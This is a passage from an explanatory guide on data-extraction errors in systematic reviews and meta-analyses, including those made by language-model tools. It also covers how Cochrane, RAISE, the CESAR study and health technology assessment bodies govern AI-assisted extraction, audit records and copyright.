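Extraction errors don't account for all of the 25% in the first row, because the irritable bowel reviews also missed 22 eligible trials and included 35 ineligible ones. The zero in the last row comes from only ten meta-analyses and is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. Hamilton and colleagues also chose reviews that reported their methods and data unusually well. Much of the variation they found came from unclear rules about which result to extract, and only three of the 27 differences in extracted data were clear errors by the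 original reviewers.

According to Mathes and colleagues, the errors found in a 2005 audit of Cochrane reviews all changed the pooled results, but none changed the reviews' conclusions. In a 2007 audit, seven of ten recalculated meta-analyses had pooled effects that were wrong by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

For comparison, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* found that removing retracted trials changed statistical significance in about 16% of the meta-analyses that had included them. Removing a whole trial is a larger change than most extraction errors cause, so it makes sense that the 6.6% in the adverse events audit is lower.

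A few errors can overturn a review's main finding. *Unreliable Findings Due to Miscalculations and Errors* critiques a meta-analysis which had found that school programmes against obesity lowered body mass index by 0.39 points (interval 0.30 to 0.47). After the critics corrected the data and excluded one study, the reduction was 0.04 points and the interval included zero. They called for the meta-analysis to be retracted.

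### Major and minor errors

A major error could change what readers conclude from a review, and a minor one could not. In Gartlehner's study within six reviews, adjudicators classed about a quarter of the errors as major. Some cases are obvious, but for numbers in a meta-analysis the answer depends on the other trials. Here is how different errors would affect the three invented trials:

| Error | Pooled risk ratio (95% interval) | I² |
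|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.97) | 0% |
| Wrong country for trial A | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.97) | 0% |
| Trial A, 13 drug deaths instead of 12 | 0.73 (0.53 to 0.99) | 0% |
| Trial A, 15 drug deaths instead of 12 | 0.75 (0.55 to 1.01) | 0% |
| Trial A left out because its deaths are marked "not reported" | 0.75 (0.53 to 1.06) | 0% |
| Trial A, arms swapped | 0.89 (0.66 to 1.21) | 55% |
| Trial B, arms swapped | 0.95 (0.70 to 1.29) | 58% |
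| Trial C, 42 placebo deaths instead of 24 | 0.59 (0.44 to 0.79) | 26% |

Three extra deaths, in trials with 144 deaths altogether, remove statistical significance but move the estimate only from 0.71 to 0.75. A careful reader would draw much the same conclusion from both estimates. The transposed 42 leaves the result significant but increases the apparent reduction in deaths from 29% to 41%, which could affect a treatment decision. Auditors can easily count changes in significance, but this measure can exaggerate some errors and miss others.

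An error can also change a trial's weight without affecting its risk ratio. *MetaRigor* (2026) compares AI systems on SELECT2, a trial of a procedure to remove blood clots. The analysis needed deaths at 90 days, when 68 of 177 patients with the procedure and 71 of 171 without it had died. One system, OpenHands CLI, instead entered deaths in hospital, which were 42 of 178 and 44 of 174. Both sets of figures give a risk ratio of 0.93, but the hospital figures roughly halve the trial's weight, from about 58 to 28.

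An average error rate does not distinguish between these cases. If a team extracts 50 data items from each of the three trials, either two wrong country names or one swapped pair of death counts leaves 148 of 150 values correct (98.7%). The pooled risk ratio stays at 0.71 with the wrong country names but rises to 0.89 with the swapped death counts.

Accuracy also differs between fields, which an overall average doesn't show. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*, people checked 1,075 extracted fields and found 92.8% correct overall, including 96.7% of sample sizes but only 91.3% of confidence intervals. A meta-analysis that pools published estimates uses their confidence intervals to weight them.

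Even when the error rate for outcome data is low, many meta-analyses will contain an error. A meta-analysis of ten trials with four counts each uses 40 numbers. If 2% of such numbers are wrong and the errors are independent, 55% of meta-analyses of this size contain at least one error. The share would be lower if errors clustered in a few difficult trials.

A more direct test is to rerun the analysis with the extracted data and compare the conclusions. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) does this for research on intercropping (growing two crops together). A medical team could run the same test on a completed review before using a model for a new one.

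### Errors that repeat across trials

Random errors partly cancel out when a meta-analysis includes many trials. Suppose 25 trials have equal weights and each log risk ratio has an independent error of typically 0.2 in either direction. The pooled error is then typically 0.2 ÷ √25, or 0.04, which changes the risk ratio by about 4%. If all 25 log risk ratios are instead too high by 0.2, the pooled error is also 0.2, and the risk ratio is about 22% too high. Adding trials with the same error doesn't reduce it, but does narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

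A language model can produce such an error by misreading every article in the same way. For example, it might always take the first column of a results table as the drug arm, although the articles print placebo first. With the arms swapped in all three invented trials, the pooled risk ratio would be 1.40 (1.03 to 1.90), so a beneficial drug would appear to increase the risk of death. I² would remain 0%, because the trials' results would be as consistent with each other as before.

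The evidence on whether errors repeat is mixed. In the test by Simmons and colleagues, nearly all the missing values were from one field. But when Gartlehner's team repeated an extraction, Claude's errors were mostly in different places, which means that many errors are closer to random.

People also repeat errors within a review. *Intermittent Catheterization*, a critique of a 2014 Cochrane review of catheters, found that data for six of the eight trials in one analysis did not match the original reports. In some cases the reviewers seemed to have put correctly extracted data under the wrong heading. A model, however, may repeat the same misreading across separate reviews, because many review teams can use the same one.

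Some errors occur at random but still push the result in one direction. Swapping a trial's two arms reverses its result, so if the drug works, swaps make it look less effective. With equal weights and equal effects, random swaps in 10% of trials would shrink the pooled log risk ratio by 20% on average, moving a risk ratio of 0.71 to 0.76. Xu and colleagues expect a similar bias towards no effect when reviewers enter zero events for an outcome that a trial did not report, provided the arms are about the same size.

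### Which data items to extract independently

The formulas point to a short list of items that deserve two independent extractions:

- For outcomes such as death, the number of events and the number of patients in each arm.
- For measurements such as blood pressure, the mean, the standard deviation and the number of patients in each arm.
- For results that the article has already calculated, the estimate and its confidence interval.

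Each number also needs its arm, time point, population and outcome definition. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) treats keeping every number attached to the right population, variables and method of analysis as a central difficulty for models. Both extractors should therefore record these details themselves rather than take them from the model along with the value. For measurements, they should also record whether a higher score is better, because reversing a scale has the same effect as swapping the arms.

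In most reviews, the country and funder need only one check. If the team plans to compare results by country or funder, those items also affect a result and belong on the list.

Independent extraction does not reliably prevent swaps, as Zhu's experiment with students showed. A useful extra step is to calculate each trial's effect from the agreed counts and compare it with the article's conclusion. If the article reports that the drug reduced deaths but the extracted counts give a risk ratio of 1.67, someone has made a mistake.

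### What a forest plot can reveal

A forest plot shows each trial's result as a square on a horizontal line, which marks the confidence interval, with the pooled result below. Reviewers can look for several signs of an extraction error:

| Sign | Possible error |
|---|---|
| One trial points the opposite way from the rest | Swapped arms or a reversed scale |
| A small trial has a very narrow interval and a large weight | Standard error entered as a standard deviation |
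| One trial has a much lower event rate in the control arm | Wrong time point or outcome |
| Two rows have the same or nearly the same numbers | One trial entered twice |
| A trial is missing although its article reports the outcome | Value wrongly marked "not reported" |

Entering a standard error as a standard deviation gives a trial with 100 patients per arm 100 times its proper weight in a fixed-effect analysis of mean differences. A reviewer could catch the SELECT2 error from the event rates in the third row, since the death rate without the procedure was 25% in hospital and 42% at 90 days.

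Reviewers can also leave out one trial at a time and recalculate the pooled result. After the swap in trial A, the pooled risk ratio is 0.89 with all three trials, 0.75 without A, 1.05 without B and 0.96 without C. Leaving out A reduces I² from 55% to zero, so A's article is the obvious one to reread. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes an automated review system that includes this analysis and range and consistency checks on the extracted data. These checks can still miss serious errors. In another trial that *MetaRigor* examines, meta-pipe reported 58 events where the correct number was 36. A range check would accept both numbers in an arm with at least 58 patients.

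High I² is a reason to look for errors, but real differences between trials can also cause it. In the obesity meta-analysis, correcting the data and excluding one study reduced I² from 86% to 54%, which left considerable variation. Low I² is weak evidence that the data are correct, particularly with few trials. Kitsiou and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for I² that extended above 50% in several of the telemonitoring meta-analyses that reported an I² of 0%.

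Errors in calculating effect sizes can change the shape of a funnel plot, which compares each trial's effect with its precision. *Inflated effect estimates for vitamin D supplementation* describes a meta-analysis with incorrectly calculated effect sizes and one placebo group counted twice. After correction, the pooled effect was much smaller and no longer significant, and the funnel plot became fairly symmetrical. When a plot is asymmetrical, reviewers often suspect that small trials with unfavourable results went unpublished, but they should check the extraction and calculations first.

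Rereading only the trials that look wrong can introduce bias, because reviewers would correct errors that make a trial disagree with the others but miss errors that make it agree, such as the reversed admissions in the telemonitoring review. It is fairer to check every row in the main forest plot against its article, starting with the most heavily weighted trials.

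## What review organisations require and how they are testing AI tools

A team that extracts data with a language model also has to satisfy the organisations that publish its review or base decisions on it. Four of these organisations agreed on common terms in November 2025: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out these terms, and all four published them in their journals.

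### The joint position statement

Review authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI, and must use it with human oversight. They must also report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as extracting numerical data, but generally do not have to report help with spelling or grammar.

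For data extraction, authors should report:

- the tool's name, its version and the date they used it
- what they used it for, and any changes they made to it
- evidence that the tool is sound and suits this particular review
- any steps they took to verify its output
- their own financial and other interests in the tool, and who funds it
- its limitations, with the likely effect of each

Authors should make these decisions when they write the protocol. Where practical, they should also publish their prompts and the tool's output.

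The statement asks authors to consider who will use the review, how much error its conclusions can tolerate and how to reduce the risk. It does not define how much checking counts as oversight or how accurate a tool has to be, so one team might check every extracted value and another only a sample, and both could claim to comply.

Cochrane's later guidance also leaves open how much checking is needed. Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* reduces the statement to four expectations: responsibility, rigour, reporting and human oversight. It treats oversight as deliberately deciding to use AI and being able to justify that decision, so review authors who meet the first three expectations also meet the fourth. A team could therefore exercise oversight without comparing every extracted value with the article.

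### The RAISE recommendations

The statement supports RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations by more than 30 authors from evidence organisations around the world. They published the first version in September 2024 and, according to Cochrane (2026), released version 4 in early March 2026. RAISE now consists of three papers. The first gives recommendations for each role, the second covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers choosing and using them.

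Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, summarise the recommendations for each group:

| Role | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Review authors | Remain responsible for the review, report AI use, meet legal and ethical standards |
| Tool developers | Build and test tools openly, disclose limitations and interests, keep monitoring the tool |
| Organisations that produce reviews | Put AI standards into their policies, support responsible use, monitor how staff use AI |

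Cochrane quotes several recommendations for developers, including that they should not market a tool for evidence synthesis without robust evaluations to support it, and should not require users to share their data for future development.

The second RAISE paper treats writing prompts for a language model as building an AI tool, so a review team that writes its own extraction prompts takes on some of a developer's duties. The team should test its prompts on different articles from those it used to refine them.

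The third RAISE paper sorts uses of AI into five categories, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". Two of them matter most for data extraction, and Cochrane reproduces their definitions. One requires human verification, which means that people must check the output carefully, typically by reading all of it. The other requires validation within the review, which means that the team must measure the tool's performance on the review's own material and find it adequate, for example comparable to human performance.

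### A model and one checker in place of two extractors

Cochrane has not announced a general rule allowing a model and one human checker to replace two human extractors. Whether a team can use this arrangement depends on the data item.

Cochrane's numbered standards recommend but do not require a second extractor for study characteristics. One person can therefore check a model's entries for these without breaking a mandatory standard, provided the team justifies and reports its use of AI. For outcome data, the standards require two people to extract independently. One person checking a model's entries does not meet this requirement as worded, because only one person is involved and they start from the model's entries. Using a model as the second independent extractor does not meet it either, because only one person extracts the data.

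Authors could argue for an exception under the position statement, but they would have to show that it does not weaken the review. The standards may also be changing. Cochrane (2026) reported in September that its AI Methods Group had led or contributed to updates of several conduct and reporting standards, including Cochrane's. Authors should check the current wording before writing a protocol.

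Cochrane's guidance is also unclear about what review authors must show. Flemyng lets users of any language model either verify its output or validate the tool within the review. Thomas and Hair list data extraction under validation and reserve verification for tasks such as drafting text. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide from a company that sells an extraction tool, interprets RAISE as allowing either. On this reading, a team that validates the tool can use the values it extracts without checking them all.

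Verification corrects errors in the current review but does not show how many the checker missed. Validation gives an error rate, though it corrects errors only in the articles used for the test.

Validation can also require people to do most of the extraction themselves, leaving little work for the model to save. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes major errors in fewer than 2% of outcome counts, a team would need to test about 150 counts and find no major errors. At four counts per trial, people would first have to extract the main outcome of 38 trials themselves. In a review of 50 trials, the model could then save work on these counts for only 12 trials. A review of ten trials has just 40 counts, too few for the test.

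The position statement offers an easier option, which is to justify a tool by citing its use in another review of similar scope. This is reasonable if the earlier team tested the tool thoroughly, but otherwise a series of reviews could rely on one weak test.

### How CESAR compares tools with people

Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool for systematic reviews. The biggest barrier to using such tools was that reviewers did not know enough about how well the tools performed. Cochrane's CESAR study could provide better evidence by testing tools across many reviews.

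*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* (CESAR), by Gartlehner and colleagues, describes a study of 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The study compares people alone, people with an AI tool, and the tool alone in screening abstracts, screening full articles and extracting data. In the human-only control, two trained researchers complete each step independently. Tools are allocated by block randomisation, which keeps group sizes balanced.

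The design comes from adaptive platform trials, which became well known during the COVID-19 pandemic for testing several treatments at once. Researchers compare each treatment with the same control group, drop those that perform poorly and add new ones without starting a new trial. Testing five AI tools in separate studies would require ten arms, five of them human-only, but with a shared control arm it requires only six. However, the comparisons are not independent, so if the people in the control arm make unusually many errors, every tool looks better.

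The separate tool-only arm could provide the model's error rate before a human check, which the earlier study within reviews could not. Comparing this arm with the AI-assisted arm would show how much people improve the tool's output, as long as both arms use the same version of the tool on the same articles.

The researchers will also measure:

- **Time**, from the start of a task to the verified output.
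- **Stability**, by running each fully automated task ten times in one day.
- **Usability**, with a standard questionnaire and open questions.
- **Effects of errors**, on meta-analyses and on ratings of the certainty of evidence.

Running an AI tool ten times in a day can reveal random variation, but not changes caused by a software update months later, such as the one that altered most of Elicit's supporting quotes.

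Gartlehner says in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that nobody has yet quantified the risk that AI errors change a review's conclusions. Cochrane's study can give only a rough estimate, because even if no conclusion changed in 15 reviews, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%.

### Choosing the tools

Developers submitted 48 proposals. Cochrane's staff removed tools that were not yet available, had not been evaluated, would cost too much or did not cover the tasks in the study. This left 18, and the nine with the highest scores went to an advisory group. The group removed two because they lacked public evaluations and ranked the other seven. Laser AI and Nested Knowledge ranked highest, and the remaining five went on a reserve list.

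Cochrane says that selecting these tools does not mean it endorses them. It chose them based on information from their developers, without testing them in practice. It also excluded tools that carry out several tasks without human oversight, so CESAR cannot show whether those tools work better.

Gartlehner, who leads the study, is affiliated with RTI International, a research institute that bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. This institutional interest could affect how readers view the results. Gartlehner disclosed it and reported no personal interest in either tool. Publishing the extracted data for both tools would let other researchers check the comparison.

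### When CESAR drops a tool

At an interim analysis, the researchers drop a tool if its results cross either of two limits. The first applies to the measured result, the second to the end of its 95% confidence interval. Flemyng and Gartlehner give somewhat different limits for data extraction:

| Measure | Drop if the result is | Drop if the confidence limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, according to Flemyng | Below 92% | Below 97% |
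| Sensitivity, according to Gartlehner | Below 90% | Below 98% |
| Major errors, according to Flemyng | Above 3% | Above 2% |
| Major errors, according to Gartlehner | Above 3% | Above 2.5% |

The second limit becomes stricter as data accumulate. If a tool correctly extracts 94 of 100 available values, its confidence interval runs from about 87% to 98%. The upper end is above 97%, so the tool stays in the study under Flemyng's limits. If it correctly extracts 940 of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 92% to 95%, and the researchers drop it even though its sensitivity is still 94%.

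The rule for major errors is ambiguous. In both published tables, the second limit applies to the upper end of the interval. But according to both accounts, researchers should drop a tool if even its most optimistic result cannot reach the target, and for errors that result is the lower end. Suppose a tool makes 15 major errors in 1,000 values, or 1.5%, with an interval from about 0.8% to 2.5%. With a limit of 2%, the researchers would drop the tool if they used the upper end and keep it if they used the lower.

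Cochrane calls the second limit a non-inferiority margin. The term normally means how much worse than the control a treatment may be, but these limits are absolute and do not depend on how well people perform in the study. They come partly from a survey of what 92 people with an interest or experience in evidence synthesis and AI expect (Flemyng, 2025, *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*). For the survey-based limits, three quarters of respondents expected more than the first limit, and three quarters expected less than the second.

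People fell short of these expectations in the earlier study within reviews. Sensitivity there was below 90% with and without Claude, so both procedures would have crossed the first limit in either version. If the human-only teams in CESAR perform similarly, the researchers could drop a tool that is more accurate than the people it would replace. A strict limit may still be right for medical evidence, but a review organisation would then have reason to apply it to people too.

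Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for later that year. In September it still expected to report findings before the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December.

### Positions of health technology assessment bodies

Health technology assessment bodies advise governments and health services on which treatments to fund, often using reviews that manufacturers submit. In a 2024 position statement on AI, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) took a cautious view and called for transparency, rigour and human supervision. Canada's Drug Agency drew on it for a similar statement, in which the agency also stressed trustworthiness and ethics and encouraged the use of AI only where it is appropriate and adds value.

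Both positions resemble Cochrane's in substance, and "human supervision" is as open to interpretation as "human oversight". The main difference is who has to judge the evidence. Cochrane's statement is for authors who will publish a review with one of the four organisations behind it. NICE also wants to help its committees and external assessment groups "understand and critique" the use of AI, according to an extract from its statement in a King's College London guide. A manufacturer that submits AI-extracted data to NICE should therefore expect independent reviewers to question how it obtained the data.

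Claudia Lenkewitz, an information specialist at Germany's assessment body, IQWiG, co-wrote RAISE and presented the guidance with Flemyng. Their slides give practical advice on choosing tools but do not set an IQWiG policy on data extraction.

PRISMA 2020, the reporting guideline that many journals require for systematic reviews, already includes items on automation tools. A group that includes Cochrane methodologists is updating it to cover AI more fully. Thomas and Hair have proposed that the US National Academies include Cochrane's four expectations in their updated standards for systematic reviews.

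### What an audit record should hold

An audit record lets someone outside the team see how a value reached the meta-analysis. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise teams to ask whether a tool records the model version and prompts. Nowak, who co-founded the company behind Laser AI, also lists the settings, a link to the passage or table, a log of decisions and a history of changes.

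For deaths in the drug arm of the invented heart failure trial, where the model entered the six-month count, a complete record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Data item | Deaths from any cause by 12 months, drug arm, with the definition then in use |
| Model | Exact version, settings and date of the run |
| Prompt | Full text, including any instructions that the software added |
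| AI pre-fill | 7 |
| Source link for the pre-fill | Results table, p. 5, six-month row |
| Human change | First reviewer changed 7 to 12 on 4 March, reason "wrong time point" |
| Source link for the final value | Results table, p. 5, 12-month row |
| Final value | 12 |

The record should also show who accepted a value without changing it. It should keep the original pre-fill, because overwriting it would remove the evidence of what the model got wrong. The number of human changes still understates the model's errors, since it excludes those the reviewers missed.

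A stored pre-fill may be the only evidence of what a hosted model returned, because a company can update or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the extraction. Teams should export the record before their access to the platform ends. If the software doesn't allow exports, as with Covidence's log of suggestions, they have to keep their own record.

Even a complete record cannot prove that a reviewer read the article. Recording the time of each decision would help a team notice suspiciously fast work, such as one person accepting 100 values in two minutes, but a long interval between decisions is weak evidence of careful reading.

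### Copyright and confidentiality

Extraction usually requires the full article, and many tools send it to an outside service. A library subscription that lets a reviewer read a paper does not necessarily permit uploading it. The position statement leaves authors responsible for complying with copyright, licences, confidentiality and data protection law.

Terms of use for AI tools vary widely, as three examples from Flemyng and Lenkewitz show. In one, users license the company to reproduce and exploit whatever they submit. In another, which covers services for individuals such as ChatGPT, the company says it may train its models on users' content. In the last, the company promises not to let any third party train models on users' content. Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise teams to consider rejecting a tool that trains on uploaded content without an opt-out.

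Cochrane applied similar rules when it selected tools for CESAR. It could exclude a tool, for example, for training on users' uploads, restricting what users could do with the output, or making it easy to import full articles without doing enough to help users avoid copyright infringement.

Even if a service promises not to train on uploaded documents, it still receives a copy, and the review team needs to know where that copy is stored, who can read it and when it will be deleted. This matters most for unpublished trial reports, manuscripts under peer review and records of individual patients. An agreement with the service may address these questions, but the team also needs permission from whoever supplied the documents.

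Publishing the audit record can also raise copyright questions, because it may contain hundreds of quotes from subscription articles. A team could publish the values, page numbers and coordinates, and keep the longer quotes in a private copy for auditors.

An organisation can avoid sending papers to an outside service by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Developers let others download these models, which include the Llama model that the UK Health Security Agency tested. The organisation can also keep the same version for the whole review, which makes the extraction easier to repeat. But it needs suitable hardware and people to maintain the system, and it has to test whether the model is accurate enough.

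An open-source extraction tool may still send papers to another company's model. Cochrane had hoped to favour open-source tools, especially those that do not depend on outside language models, but it received fewer mature proposals than expected. The only open-source tool among the final seven could not extract data. Running a tool entirely locally does not resolve every copyright question, because a publisher's licence may still restrict automated analysis.
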